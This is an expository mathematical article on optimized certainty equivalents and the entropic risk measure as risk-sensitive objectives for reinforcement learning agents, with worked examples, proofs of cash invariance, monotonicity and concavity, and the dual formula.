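# Optimized certainty equivalents and entropic risk as objectives for learning agents

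## Background: gambles, utility and sequential decisions

An optimized certainty equivalent (OCE) is a single number that stands for an uncertain reward, in the same units as the reward, and accounts for a dislike of risk. It is the largest value of b + E[u(X − b)] over all sure amounts b, where X is the reward, u is a utility function and E is the average over possible outcomes. Aharon Ben-Tal and Marc Teboulle introduced the idea in 1986, and *An Old-New Concept of Convex Risk Measures* (Ben-Tal and Teboulle, 2007) connected it to the theory of risk measures that had since developed in finance. More recently it has become an objective in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards how to act. The usual objective there, the average total reward, can be a poor guide when the spread of outcomes also matters. *On the Sample Complexity of Discounted Reinforcement Learning with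 Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (Mortensen and Talebi, 2026) gives medical treatment, finance and transportation as examples.

### Expected utility and the certainty equivalent

A coin that pays 1 on heads and 0 on tails, with equal chance, pays 1/2 on average. For a long time mathematicians treated the average payment as the proper price of any gamble. Bernoulli's *Exposition of a New Theory on the Measurement of Risk* (1738, English translation 1954) gives a counterexample. A very poor man holds a lottery ticket that will yield either 20,000 ducats or nothing, with equal chance, so its average payment is 10,000. Bernoulli thought the man would do well to sell it for 9,000, and that a rich man would do well to buy it at that price. If both judgments are right, no single price is correct for everybody.

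Bernoulli's remedy was to average the money's utility, or usefulness, instead of the money itself, and then find the sure profit with that utility. In modern notation, the expected utility of X is E[u(X)], the sum of each outcome's utility times its probability. The certainty equivalent, u^{-1}(E[u(X)]), is the sure amount that the agent values the same as the gamble. With u(x) = √x, for instance, the coin has an expected utility of 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 0 = 1/2. The sure amount whose square root is 1/2 is 1/4, so this agent would trade the coin for anything above 0.25.

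The shape of u determines the agent's attitude to risk. The square root is concave, meaning it rises ever more slowly, so moving from 1/2 up to 1 adds less utility than moving from 1/2 down to 0 takes away. A sure 1/2 therefore has a utility of about 0.71, above the coin's expected utility of 0.5. Föllmer, Schied and Weber (2007), in *Robust preferences and robust portfolio choice*, define risk aversion as strictly preferring the average of any gamble with an uncertain outcome, received for certain, to the gamble itself, which is equivalent to strict concavity of u. The gap between the average and the certainty equivalent is the risk premium, which is 0.25 for the coin. A straight-line u has no risk premium, and economists call an agent with such a u risk-neutral. A convex u such as x² gives the coin a certainty equivalent of about 0.71, more than its average.

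Utility has no natural unit. Replacing u by 3u + 5 changes expected utilities but leaves every certainty equivalent unchanged, because the inverse function undoes the rescaling. The expected utilities of two agents are therefore not comparable as numbers, whereas their certainty equivalents are both amounts of money, or of whatever the reward consists of.

The standard argument for averaging utilities, rather than combining them in some other way, is a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in 1944. Two of its main assumptions are independence and the Archimedean axiom. Independence requires that if gamble A is better than gamble B, then a chance of getting A, and otherwise gamble C, is better than the same chance of getting B, and otherwise C. The Archimedean axiom rules out outcomes so bad that no chance of them, however small, is tolerable. Anyone whose preferences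 satisfy these axioms and some regularity conditions chooses as if maximizing E[u(X)] for some utility function u.

### How the value of a gamble depends on wealth

Suppose an agent has utility log(w) for total wealth w, as Bernoulli proposed, and someone offers it an even bet to win 11 or lose 10. The average gain is 0.5. Under this utility, the certainty equivalent of two equally likely wealth levels is the square root of their product.

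- At wealth 100 the outcomes are 111 and 90, and √(111 × 90) ≈ 99.95. This is less than 100, and the agent refuses.
- At wealth 1,000 they are 1,011 and 990, and √(1,011 × 990) ≈ 1,000.44. The agent accepts.

The decision changes at a wealth of exactly 110. Bernoulli derived the general rule for even bets: with wealth w and a possible gain g, the largest stake worth risking is wg/(w + g). For a gain of 11, that is 9.91 at wealth 100 and 10.88 at wealth 1,000, so a stake of 10 is too large at the lower wealth but acceptable at the higher one. The same reasoning applies to insurance. Bernoulli's merchant Caius expects goods worth 10,000 rubles by sea, on a route where five ships in a hundred are lost. The only insurance on offer costs 800 rubles. The average loss is just 500 rubles, but Caius should still buy the insurance if the rest of his fortune is below about 5,043 rubles, and go without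 it if the rest is above that.

This is attractive as a description of people but awkward as a way to value a gamble, because the gamble's value now depends on unrelated money. It violates cash invariance, which requires that adding a sure amount c to the reward raise its value by exactly c. Square-root utility also violates this property, since a coin that pays 1 or 0 is worth 0.25, but a coin that pays 2 or 1 is worth ((√2 + 1)/2)² ≈ 1.457 rather than 1.25.

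Few utility functions make the plain certainty equivalent cash-invariant, and a short calculation shows why. For an agent with wealth w, a small fair gamble of plus or minus ε has a risk premium of roughly (ε²/2) × (−u″(w)/u′(w)). The ratio −u″/u′ is the usual measure of local risk aversion; Pratt (2013), in *Risk aversion in the small and in the large*, a reprint of a 1964 paper, relates it to the risk premium and to the idea that risk aversion declines with wealth. For log utility the ratio is 1/w, so the premium depends on wealth. Cash invariance requires the ratio to be the same at every w. If that constant is zero, u is linear; otherwise u is exponential. Kupper and Schachermayer (2009), in *Representation Results for Law Invariant Time Consistent Functions*, credit the general result to the actuary Hans Gerber: the plain certainty equivalent is cash-invariant if and only if u is linear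 or exponential. According to *Premium principles and translation invariance* (1984), most of the classical insurance pricing rules that build risk aversion into a premium also lack the property outside those two cases.

Whether cash invariance is desirable is open to argument. Someone who maximizes the expectation of a concave utility and refuses the 11-for-10 bet at every level of wealth must also refuse an even bet to lose 100 or win any sum, however large. This result, known as Rabin's paradox, bears directly on exponential utility, because an agent with that utility refuses a given bet either at every level of wealth or at none. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) lists risk aversion among four major challenges to expected utility, which is still the prevailing theory. The case for cash invariance is strongest when the value assigned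 to a gamble is used as an amount of money, which is how finance came to require it.

### What finance requires of a risk measure

Banks and their regulators need to know how much capital an uncertain position requires. The risk ρ(X) of a position X is usually defined as the smallest amount of cash that makes the position acceptable when added to it. This definition implies cash invariance, meaning that adding 5 in cash to a position reduces the capital it needs by 5.

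In financial texts, the goal is to minimize risk, ρ, and adding a sure gain lowers it. Learning agents maximize, so from here on X is a reward and we maximize its value, φ(X) = −ρ(X). Föllmer and colleagues make the same switch and call φ a monetary utility functional. When a paper works with losses, we change the signs in its formulas to match.

In these terms the usual requirements are as follows.

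- **Monotonicity.** If Y pays at least as much as X in every scenario, then φ(Y) ≥ φ(X).
- **Cash invariance.** φ(X + c) = φ(X) + c for every sure amount c.
- **Convexity.** φ(λX + (1 − λ)Y) ≥ λφ(X) + (1 − λ)φ(Y) for λ between 0 and 1, so a blend of two positions is worth at least the blend of their values. The name comes from ρ, which is convex; φ is concave.
- **Positive homogeneity.** φ(λX) = λφ(X) for λ ≥ 0, so doubling the stakes doubles the value.

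*Coherent Measures of Risk* (Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues, 1999) defines a coherent risk measure as one that has four properties, which together are equivalent to the list above. A measure that has the first three listed properties is a convex risk measure, and the OCE with its sign reversed is always one.

Convexity means that diversification should not increase risk, and the most common risk measure in banking, Value at Risk, violates it. In the reward convention, Value at Risk at level τ is the highest threshold that X falls below with probability at most τ. Weber's coin example in *Utility-Based Shortfall Risk & Optimized Certainty Equivalents* carries over directly to the coin that pays 1 or 0. At level 50%, the coin's value is 1, because it pays less than 1 exactly half the time. A holding of half of each of two independent coins pays 1, 1/2 or 0 with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4.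 Its value is only 1/2, though its average is the same and its spread is smaller. Value at Risk also ignores the size of rare losses, so at level 1%, a 1% chance of losing 1 and a 1% chance of losing a fortune get the same value.

Positive homogeneity has weaker support. Föllmer and Weber (2015), in *The Axiomatic Approach to Risk Measures for Capital Determination*, call it questionable from a financial point of view, because an acceptable position stays acceptable at a million times the size. They add that judging acceptability by expected utility, with a strictly concave u, gives a measure that is convex but not coherent. The square-root certainty equivalent is positively homogeneous (a fair coin that pays 2 or 0 is worth 0.5, twice the 0.25 that a coin paying 1 or 0 is worth) but not cash invariant.

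### Markov decision processes

A learning agent makes many decisions, each of which affects later gambles. The standard model for this is the Markov decision process. At each step the agent is in some state, such as a position on a map or a patient's condition, and picks an action. It receives a reward and moves to a new state at random, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action. A policy is a rule that picks an action for each state. The process may stop after a fixed number of steps, the horizon H, or run forever with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that multiplies the reward t steps ahead by γ^t. If each reward lies between 0 and 1, the total is at most H in the first case and the discounted total is at most 1/(1 − γ) in the second, which is why 1/(1 − γ) is called the "effective horizon".

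The value function V^π(s) is the average total reward from state s onwards under policy π, and V^⋆(s) is the best that any policy can achieve. For the ordinary, risk-neutral objective with discounting, the best value satisfies the Bellman equation:

V^⋆(s) = max over a of ( r(s, a) + γ E[V^⋆(s′)] ),

where r(s, a) is the reward for action a in state s, and s′ is the random next state. With a finite horizon the agent can solve the corresponding equation backwards from the last step. Suppose that at the start it can either take a sure 0.4 and stop, or flip the coin and collect 1 or 0 at the next step. At the second step the heads state is worth 1 and the tails state 0. One step earlier, without discounting, flipping is worth 0.5, and the agent flips. With discounting, flipping is worth 0.5γ and wins only if γ exceeds 0.8.

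This recursion works because the average of a total is the first reward plus the average of the rest. The square-root utility of the total reward does not separate in this way. An agent that has earned nothing so far values the coin at 0.25, so it takes the safe 0.4. If it had already earned 1, its certainty equivalent would be 1.457 with the coin and 1.4 with the safe choice, so it would flip the coin. The best action differs even though the state is the same, because past rewards affect the choice as wealth did in Bernoulli's examples. Cash invariance removes this difficulty when the past reward is the same on every path, but generally not when past rewards were random.

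One common response is a static objective, which applies the risk measure once, to the total reward, and usually has no Bellman equation in the original states. The other is a recursive objective, which replaces the average in the Bellman equation with the risk measure, applied at every step to the value of what follows. Mortensen and Talebi regard the choice between them as a modelling choice. A static objective can let the agent pass through dangerous states as long as the risk of the whole run stays under control, while a recursive one can make the agent too cautious.

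### Regret and sample complexity

All of this assumes that the agent knows the probabilities. In learning problems it has to estimate them from data, and theorists measure how well it does so in two main ways.

Regret suits an agent that learns while it acts. It is the total, over all episodes (runs through the process), of the gap between the best possible value and the value of the policy the agent used. In the example above, an agent that always takes the 0.4 instead of the coin loses 0.1 per episode, for a regret of 100 after 1,000 episodes. If an agent learns well, its regret grows more slowly than the number of episodes, so its average loss per episode shrinks towards zero.

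Sample complexity is the amount of data an agent needs to find a good answer, regardless of the mistakes it makes while learning. Mortensen and Talebi give the learner a simulator that returns a random next state for any state and action. They ask how many draws it needs to find, with probability at least 1 − δ, a policy whose value is within ε of the best in every state. In the offline setting, the agent can't experiment, because the losses from risky actions would be too large, and has only a fixed set of past records. *Provably Efficient Risk-Sensitive Offline Reinforcement Learning via Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2026) studies this setting.

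After n flips of a fair coin, the typical error in the estimated chance of heads is 0.5/√n, or 0.05 after 100 flips and 0.005 after 10,000, so ten times the precision takes a hundred times as much data. Long horizons need more data still, because small errors about each step accumulate. For the risk-neutral objective with S states, A actions and discount factor γ, earlier work that Mortensen and Talebi review puts the number of draws needed for error ε at about SA/(ε²(1 − γ)³), up to constants and logarithmic factors. Moving γ from 0.9 to 0.99 therefore multiplies the data needed by a thousand. The proofs of this result rely on the objective being an average of summed rewards, so they do not generally carry over to risk-sensitive objectives.

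## The optimized certainty equivalent and its relation to expected utility

The OCE keeps the utility function but removes the dependence on other wealth that most plain certainty equivalents have, at the cost of a maximization over one extra number, b:

OCE(X) = sup over b of ( b + E[u(X − b)] ).

Here sup, the supremum, means the largest value, or the limit that the values approach if no b attains it.

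The formula came from optimization rather than finance. Ben-Tal and Teboulle (1986), in *Expected Utility, Penalty Functions, and Duality in Stochastic Nonlinear Programming*, studied planning problems whose constraints contain random quantities. The usual tool for such problems is the Lagrangian, which adds each constraint to the objective, weighted by a multiplier. Replacing its random part with a certainty equivalent gave them a penalty for violating the constraints on average. To build a theory of the dual problem, where the multipliers are the unknowns, they needed another way to turn a random amount into a sure one, which they called the "new certainty equivalent".

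### Taking part of the reward in advance

Xu, Gao and He (2023), in *Regret Bounds for Markov Decision Processes with Recursive Optimized Certainty Equivalents*, explain the formula as a choice between present and future consumption. Someone expects an uncertain income X and can spend part of it, b, today. The amount b counts at face value, and the remainder, X − b, counts at its expected utility. The OCE is the total under the best choice of b. The amount b can exceed the realized income, in which case the remainder is a debt, which a concave u penalizes more than it rewards a surplus of the same size.

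Suppose u(t) = log(1 + t), with natural logarithms, and a coin pays 1 or 0 with equal probability. If the agent takes nothing in advance, the total is ½ log 2 ≈ 0.347. If it takes 0.5, the total is 0.5 + ½ log(1.5 × 0.5) ≈ 0.356. Taking b ≈ 0.293 gives the largest total, about 0.387, which is the coin's OCE.

The plain certainty equivalent under the same u is √2 − 1 ≈ 0.414, which differs from the OCE. If we add a sure 1,000 to the coin's payoff, the plain certainty equivalent becomes about 1,000.5, because an agent that much richer values the coin at nearly its average. The OCE becomes 1,000.387.

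### What the conditions on u are for

The standard definition requires that u is concave and nondecreasing, that u(0) = 0, and that 1 is a slope of u at 0. (If u has a kink at 0, its slopes there are the slopes of the lines that touch the graph at 0 and never go below it.) Concavity and the last two conditions imply that u(t) ≤ t for all t, and much of what follows depends on this inequality.

The concavity of u makes the agent averse to risk. Requiring that u never decrease ensures that a larger reward is never worth less. In *An axiomatic foundation for optimized certainty equivalents*, Blier-Wong, Lauzier and Van Oosten (2026) also study the wider class without this requirement, which includes the ordinary mean-variance criterion.

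The condition u(0) = 0 fixes the zero point of the OCE. Adding 5 to u would add 5 to every OCE, so a certain reward of 0 would have an OCE of 5.

The slope condition determines how much future reward is worth relative to present reward. With u(t) = 2t, the total is 2E[X] − b, which grows without limit as b falls, because the agent gains by moving ever more reward from the present to the future, where it counts double. With u(t) = t/2, the total grows without limit as b rises. If u has slope 1 at some point other than 0, the OCE is finite, but a certain reward of 0 may not have value 0. Shifting u corrects this. Černý, Ruf and Schweizer (2026), in *Cash-invariant hull representation of divergence preferences*, show that once the value of a zero reward is set to 0, every valuation of this kind that is finite for all bounded rewards has a u with u(0) = 0 and slope 1 at 0, so the normalization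 loses no generality.

These conditions leave less freedom in choosing u than expected utility does. Scaling u changes the OCE but not the plain certainty equivalent. Doubling log(1 + t) and then restoring the normalization gives 2 log(1 + t/2), which raises the coin's OCE from 0.387 to 0.439. Blier-Wong and colleagues prove that, except when the OCE is just the mean, two utility functions give the same OCE only if one is a shift of the other, of the form u(t + c) − c. Knowing how someone ranks gambles by expected utility is therefore not enough to choose u for an OCE. The scale of u also matters, because the formula adds utility to money. For this reason, Arai, Asano and Nishide (2017) object in *Optimal Initial Capital Induced by the Optimized Certainty Equivalent* that the OCE is not a monetary amount when u represents only a ranking.

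### How to find the best b

Suppose u is smooth and X is bounded, and write G(b) = b + E[u(X − b)]. This function is concave in b, so a point where its derivative vanishes is a maximum. The derivative is 1 − E[u′(X − b)], and the condition for the best b is therefore

E[u′(X − b)] = 1.

Taking one more unit in advance adds 1 now and reduces later expected utility by the expected marginal utility. These two amounts are equal at the best b. For the coin, this condition is ½ (1/(2 − b) + 1/(1 − b)) = 1, so b = 1 − 1/√2 ≈ 0.293.

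Arai and colleagues show that a solution lies between the smallest and the largest outcome, under the mild extra assumption that u(t) < t for negative t. If b equals the smallest outcome, X − b is never negative, so the slope of u is at most 1 and the derivative of G is at least 0. If b equals the largest outcome, X − b is never positive, so the slope is at least 1 and the derivative is at most 0. The derivative must therefore be 0 somewhere in between. A similar comparison covers utilities with kinks, since raising b from below the smallest outcome up to it gains at least as much now as it loses later. These limits narrow the search for b in computation. Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *A Reductions Approach to Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents*, assume that an agent's total reward lies between 0 and 1, so they need to consider only b between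 0 and 1.

The best b need not be unique. When u(t) = t, b cancels out, so every b is equally good. Arai and colleagues call the largest best b the "optimal initial capital" and propose using it to set insurance premiums. Under their assumptions, it equals the OCE for every gamble only if u is exponential. For the coin under log(1 + t), the optimal initial capital is 0.293 and the OCE is 0.387.

For unbounded rewards, the optimality condition can fail. Černý and colleagues construct a gamble with very rare, very bad outcomes for which the expected marginal utility at the best b is below 1. This would normally favor increasing b, the amount taken in advance, but any increase, however small, sends the expected utility of the remainder to minus infinity.

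### Four properties and their proofs

Cash invariance follows from a change of variable. Substituting b = b′ + c in the formula for OCE(X + c) gives c + b′ + E[u(X − b′)], whose supremum over b′ is c + OCE(X). The agent takes the sure amount c in advance, at face value, and then faces the same problem as before. This argument uses none of the conditions on u.

The optimized certainty equivalent is monotone because u is nondecreasing. If Y pays at least as much as X in every scenario, then E[u(Y − b)] ≥ E[u(X − b)] for each b. Adding b to both sides and taking the supremum over b preserves the inequality, so the optimized certainty equivalent of Y is at least that of X.

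To prove concavity, let b₁ and b₂ be any budgets for X and Y, and let the blend λX + (1 − λ)Y have the budget λb₁ + (1 − λ)b₂. The blend's remainder is λ(X − b₁) + (1 − λ)(Y − b₂), and since u is concave, the utility of this remainder is at least λu(X − b₁) + (1 − λ)u(Y − b₂) in every scenario. Taking averages, adding the blend's budget to both sides and choosing the best b₁ and b₂ gives OCE(λX + (1 − λ)Y) ≥ λOCE(X) + (1 − λ)OCE(Y). The same proofs work for several positions, each with its own budget, as *Multivariate Optimized Certainty Equivalent Risk Measures and their Numerical Computation* (2022) shows for losses.

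Because u(t) ≤ t, every b satisfies b + E[u(X − b)] ≤ b + E[X − b] = E[X], so the OCE is at most the mean. Xu and colleagues, following Ben-Tal and Teboulle, point out that the converse also holds. If u(t) exceeded t at some t, choosing b = 0 would give the sure amount t an OCE above t. A sure amount c has an OCE of exactly c, since b = c attains the upper bound. If u(t) < t for every t except 0, every gamble with an uncertain outcome has an OCE below its mean.

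The OCE is also risk-averse in a stronger sense. Spreading out a gamble's outcomes without changing its mean cannot raise the expectation of a concave function. It therefore cannot raise E[u(X − b)] for any b, so it cannot raise the OCE.

### Where the OCE agrees with expected utility

For a fixed b, the expression b + E[u(X − b)] is an ordinary expected utility, with utility function v(x) = b + u(x − b). The graph of v is the graph of u shifted right by b and up by b. The OCE of X is the largest of these expected utilities over all b. An agent that used the same b for every gamble would be an expected-utility maximizer, and the OCE agent differs only in choosing b separately for each gamble.

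The OCE is the smallest cash-invariant valuation that is never below E[u(X)]. Černý and colleagues call this the cash-invariant hull. Setting b = 0 shows that the OCE is at least E[u(X)]. If ψ is any cash-invariant valuation with ψ(X) ≥ E[u(X)] for all X, then ψ(X) = b + ψ(X − b) ≥ b + E[u(X − b)] for every b, so ψ(X) ≥ OCE(X).

The OCE is sometimes described as a generalization of expected utility, a description that needs care. The two rank all gambles identically in two cases. If u is linear, the OCE is the mean. If u is exponential, the OCE is the ordinary certainty equivalent of that utility (the next section has the derivation).

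The linear and exponential rankings are the only expected-utility rankings that an OCE can reproduce. Suppose an OCE ranks gambles the way E[v(X)] does for some strictly increasing, continuous v. The OCE of a sure amount is that amount, so the OCE of a gamble must equal its certainty equivalent under v. But the OCE is cash-invariant, and by Gerber's result a certainty equivalent is cash-invariant only if v is linear or exponential. No OCE, even one built from a logarithm, can therefore reproduce the logarithmic ranking, under which the 11-for-10 bet is unacceptable at wealth 100 and acceptable at wealth 1,000. Some OCE rankings also match no expected-utility ranking, so neither family contains the other.

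What the OCE gives up outside the overlap is the independence axiom. With u(t) = log(1 + t), compare the coin with a sure 0.35. The coin is better, at 0.387. Now put each behind a second fair coin that pays 10 on heads and leads to the original option on tails. Independence says that the comparison should come out the same way. Under the OCE it does not:

| Reward | Expected utility, log(1 + t) | OCE, same u |
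|---|---|---|
| The coin | 0.347 | 0.387 |
| A sure 0.35 | 0.300 | 0.350 |
| Half a chance of 10, otherwise the coin | 1.372 | 1.632 |
| Half a chance of 10, otherwise 0.35 | 1.349 | 1.663 |

The prospect of 10 leads the agent to take more in advance, raising its best b for the coin from 0.293 to about 0.672. The agent is then more exposed if the 10 does not arrive, so the sure 0.35 becomes the better fallback. More generally, Blier-Wong and colleagues prove that in the standard class, where u never decreases, only the mean and the exponential case satisfy an independence condition of this type.

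The last two rows also contradict a footnote in which Arai and colleagues write that the OCE and the plain certainty equivalent order gambles identically for any u. The two orderings can differ for a single u, but X has at least the expected utility of Y under every concave, non-decreasing u if and only if every OCE values X at least as highly as Y.

Expected utility is linear in the probabilities, so the expected utility of a coin toss between two gambles is the average of their expected utilities. The OCE of the toss is at most the average of the two OCEs, because the agent must choose a single b before it knows which gamble it will face.

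### The case for and against cash invariance

Cash invariance lets the OCE serve as an amount of money and also separates sure gains from the risky part. If the agent knows the current reward, it can add that reward to the OCE of what follows, as Xu and colleagues do in their version of the Bellman equation.

Blier-Wong and colleagues give a different argument, which derives cash invariance instead of assuming it. Two institutions with the same risk measure must each take one of two uncertain positions, X and Y, and a fair coin decides who gets which. Before the toss, they may agree on a side payment from whoever draws X to whoever draws Y. Their axiom, Fair-Coin Compensation, requires that the best side payment fully offset the extra risk of the toss, so that each institution values its prospect at the average of φ(X) and φ(Y). Together with two standard axioms (a sure amount is worth itself,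 and more spread is never better), this characterizes the OCEs. Adding the condition that larger rewards are never worse gives exactly the standard OCEs.

This example shows why an OCE passes. Let X be the coin and Y a sure 1, again with u(t) = log(1 + t). Without a side payment, each institution faces a 3/4 chance of 1 and a 1/4 chance of 0, which is worth 0.631. The best b is 0.293 for the coin and 1 for the sure amount. If the holder of the sure 1 pays 0.354 to the holder of the coin, the best b for both positions is 0.646, so the institutions lose nothing by choosing b before the toss that assigns the positions. Each institution's prospect is then worth 0.693, the average of the OCEs of Y and X, which are 1 and 0.387.

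The axiom implies cash invariance. Side payments turn the pair X + c and −c into the pair X and 0, and vice versa, so by the axiom the best results for the two pairs must be equal: φ(X + c) + φ(−c) = φ(X) + φ(0). Since φ(−c) = −c and φ(0) = 0, it follows that φ(X + c) = φ(X) + c. How convincing this argument is depends on how natural one finds the axiom. The axiom does separate OCEs from otherwise similar measures, since an average of two OCEs can fail it, and Value at Risk fails it at every level.

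People take bigger risks as they get richer, and cash invariance rules this out. An OCE can imitate the risk attitude of someone with wealth w, through the normalized logarithm u(t) = w log(1 + t/w), but it keeps that attitude at every level of wealth. With w = 100, the agent values the 11-for-10 bet at about −0.05 and refuses it, even if it owns a million. With w = 1,000, it values the bet at about 0.44 and accepts it, even if it owns 20. An agent could update w as its wealth changes, but it would then be using a different OCE at each level of wealth, and its overall valuation would no longer be cash-invariant. Cash invariance is even harder to defend when rewards are not money. If the reward measures a patient's health, for example, a sure improvement may change the right attitude to the remaining risks.

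Rabin's paradox does not carry over to OCEs in general. An agent that maximizes the OCE with w = 100 refuses the 11-for-10 bet at every level of wealth, yet it accepts an even bet to lose 100 or win 400, which it values at about 0.8. No risk-averse expected-utility maximizer with the same refusals could accept that bet. Exponential utility satisfies both cash invariance and the independence axiom, but it is subject to the paradox. Other OCEs are also cash invariant and can escape the paradox, but they violate independence.

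### The dual form: pessimism about probabilities

The OCE has a second formula in which u does not appear directly. Let P be the agent's model of the probabilities and Q an alternative model, and let Z = dQ/dP be the ratio of the two. If P gives an outcome probability 1/2 and Q gives it 1/4, then Z = 1/2 at that outcome. Define

φ(y) = sup over t of ( u(t) − ty ).

Then

OCE(X) = min over Q of ( E_Q[X] + E[φ(dQ/dP)] ),

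where E_Q is the average under Q and E, as before, the average under P. (This φ is a function of a number y, not the valuation φ(X) above.) The agent takes the average reward under the least favourable alternative, but each alternative carries a penalty that depends on how far it is from P.

The penalty is a φ-divergence, a family of measures of how much two probability distributions differ that includes relative entropy. The assumptions on u give φ the properties it needs. Because u(0) = 0, choosing t = 0 shows that φ is never negative. Because u(t) ≤ t, φ(1) = 0, so the model P itself has zero penalty. Because u never decreases, φ is infinite for negative y, which rules out negative probabilities.

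One half of the proof is a single line. By the definition of φ, u(t) ≤ ty + φ(y) for all t and y. Put t = X − b and y = Z, and take averages under P:

E[u(X − b)] ≤ E_Q[X] − b + E[φ(Z)].

Because the probabilities in Q add up to 1, E_Q[X − b] = E_Q[X] − b. Moving b to the left-hand side of the inequality shows that b + E[u(X − b)] is at most E_Q[X] + E[φ(Z)] for every b and every Q. Hence the OCE is at most the right-hand side of the dual formula.

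For the other half, we need a Q that attains equality. Take the smooth case, let b be the best budget, and set Z = u′(X − b). This is a valid density because u never decreases, so Z is never negative, and the optimality condition for b makes its average 1. For a concave u, the supremum in φ(u′(t)) occurs at t, so u(t) = t u′(t) + φ(u′(t)), and the inequality above becomes an equality. The optimality condition for b is therefore the same equation as the requirement that Q have total probability 1. The least favourable model puts more weight on bad outcomes, where marginal utility is high.

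For the logarithmic u, φ(y) = y − 1 − log y. At the coin's best b, Z is 0.586 on heads and 1.414 on tails, so the agent behaves as if the probability of heads were 29.3% instead of 50%. The average reward under those odds is 0.293. Adding the penalty of 0.094 gives the 0.387 found earlier.

Expected utility has almost the same dual. *Constructing Uncertainty Sets for Robust Risk Measures* (Jin, Laeven and colleagues, 2024) compares the two. E[u(X)] is also a minimum of weighted rewards plus the φ penalty, but the weights can be any non-negative numbers and need not add up to 1. For the coin under log(1 + t), the minimizing weights are 1/4 on heads and 1/2 on tails, a total of 3/4, and the result is 0.347. Adding a sure amount c to the reward adds c times the total weight to the sum, so the optimized certainty equivalent, whose weights must add up to 1, rises by exactly c, while expected utility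 generally does not.

In 2007 Ben‐Tal and Teboulle proved the dual formula for bounded rewards, under conditions on u. Černý and colleagues extend it to unbounded rewards, for any convex φ that is lower semicontinuous (a weak form of continuity), though the minimum may then be a limit that no single Q attains. The right-hand side was already known in economics as the "divergence preferences" that Maccheroni, Marinacci and Rustichini introduced in 2006 to describe people who do not fully trust their probabilities. *Conditional divergence risk measures* (Principi and Maccheroni, 2022) proves a version for an agent that already has some information when it evaluates the gamble. The budget b may then depend on that information, and the alternatives Q must match P on everything the agent already knows.

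The dual form of the OCE can be read as describing an agent that suspects P is wrong and prepares for errors in the harmful direction, with less concern for models further from P. This reading is fair but has two limits. First, Q can change the probabilities of outcomes but must give zero probability to any outcome that P rules out, so the caution does not extend to events nobody has thought of. Second, because the primal and dual formulas are equal for every gamble, we cannot tell from choices alone whether an agent trusts P and dislikes risk or distrusts P and is indifferent to risk.

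Jin and colleagues think a risk measure alone is not enough for an agent that seriously doubts its model, because risk measures are very sensitive to errors in the probabilities of extreme losses. They use two penalties, one for risk aversion and one for distrust of the model, and the second has to suit the first. With an exponential u, a normally distributed reward and relative entropy as the second penalty, the value is minus infinity, because some alternative models have a finite penalty but tails so heavy that exponential utility has no finite average. Replacing relative entropy with a polynomial penalty of degree above 1 keeps the value finite.

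## How exponential utility becomes the entropic risk measure

For one family of utility functions, the maximization over b has an exact solution that fits on one line. The family is

u(t) = (1 − e^{−at})/a,

where a > 0 is the agent's risk aversion. Here u(0) = 0, and the slope e^{−at} equals 1 at t = 0, so u meets the conditions for an OCE. The ratio −u″/u′ equals a for every t, so the agent's local risk aversion is the same at every level of wealth. The value that comes out is the entropic risk measure. Marthe, Bounan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Risk-sensitive Planning via Entropic Risk Measures*, credit Howard and Matheson (1972) with bringing it to Markov decision processes.

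Papers use different signs for the parameter. *Provably Efficient Offline Discounted Reinforcement Learning under Recursive Entropic Risk* (Bahrami, Mortensen and Talebi, 2026) uses the utility function above with β in place of a, whereas Marthe and colleagues write β for −a.

### Solving for the best b

Write M = E[e^{−aX}]. Since b is a sure amount, the factor e^{ab} comes out of the average, and the expression to maximize is

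b + E[u(X − b)] = b + 1/a − e^{ab}M/a.

Its derivative in b is 1 − e^{ab}M, which is zero when e^{ab} = 1/M. Taking logarithms gives the best budget:

b = −(1/a) log M = −(1/a) log E[e^{−aX}].

The second derivative, −a e^{ab}M, is negative everywhere, so this is the only maximum. At this b the product e^{ab}M equals 1, the last two terms of the expression cancel, and only b remains:

OCE(X) = −(1/a) log E[e^{−aX}].

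So the best budget b equals the value. The remainder X − b then has zero expected utility, so the agent takes the gamble's whole value in advance and is indifferent between keeping the remainder and giving it up.

For the coin that pays 1 on heads and 0 on tails, at a = 1, e^{−X} is 0.368 on heads and 1 on tails, so M ≈ 0.684 and the value is −log 0.684 ≈ 0.380. At a = 2, M ≈ 0.568 and the value is about 0.283. Both values are below the mean of 0.5.

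The formula also describes a risk-seeking agent when a is negative, but u is then convex. The point where the derivative is zero becomes a minimum, and the expression grows without limit as b falls. The entropic risk measure is therefore an OCE only for a > 0, as Bahrami and colleagues point out.

### The certainty equivalent gives the same number

The inverse of u is u^{−1}(y) = −(1/a) log(1 − ay). The expected utility of X is (1 − M)/a, so 1 − aE[u(X)] = M. The plain certainty equivalent is therefore −(1/a) log M, which we get without any maximization.

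Both (1 − M)/a and −(1/a) log M rise when M falls, so an agent that maximizes expected exponential utility and one that maximizes entropic risk choose the same gamble, but the two objectives are on different scales. At a = 1 the coin has an expected utility of 0.316 and an entropic value of 0.380. Adding a sure 10 to the payoff raises the entropic value to 10.380 and the expected utility to 0.99997. Expected utility cannot exceed 1/a, so large rewards all have utilities just below 1/a.

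With the extra 10, an estimation error of 0.00001 in the expected utility changes the entropic value by about 0.3. An algorithm that only has to rank policies can compare E[e^{−aX}] without taking the logarithm, if it has enough numerical precision. The logarithm is needed to report how much better one policy is than another in units of reward.

### From the mean to the worst outcome

For small a, the series e^{−aX} = 1 − aX + a²X²/2 − … gives M ≈ 1 − aE[X] + a²E[X²]/2. Using log(1 + z) ≈ z − z²/2 and keeping terms up to a², log M ≈ −aE[X] + (a²/2)(E[X²] − E[X]²). The last bracket is the variance, so dividing by −a gives

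−(1/a) log E[e^{−aX}] ≈ E[X] − (a/2) Var(X).

As a goes to 0, the value approaches the mean. The table compares the exact value with the approximation for the coin, whose variance is 1/4.

| a | Entropic value | Mean minus (a/2) × variance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.488 | 0.488 |
| 1 | 0.380 | 0.375 |
| 2 | 0.283 | 0.250 |
| 5 | 0.137 | −0.125 |
| 10 | 0.069 | −0.750 |

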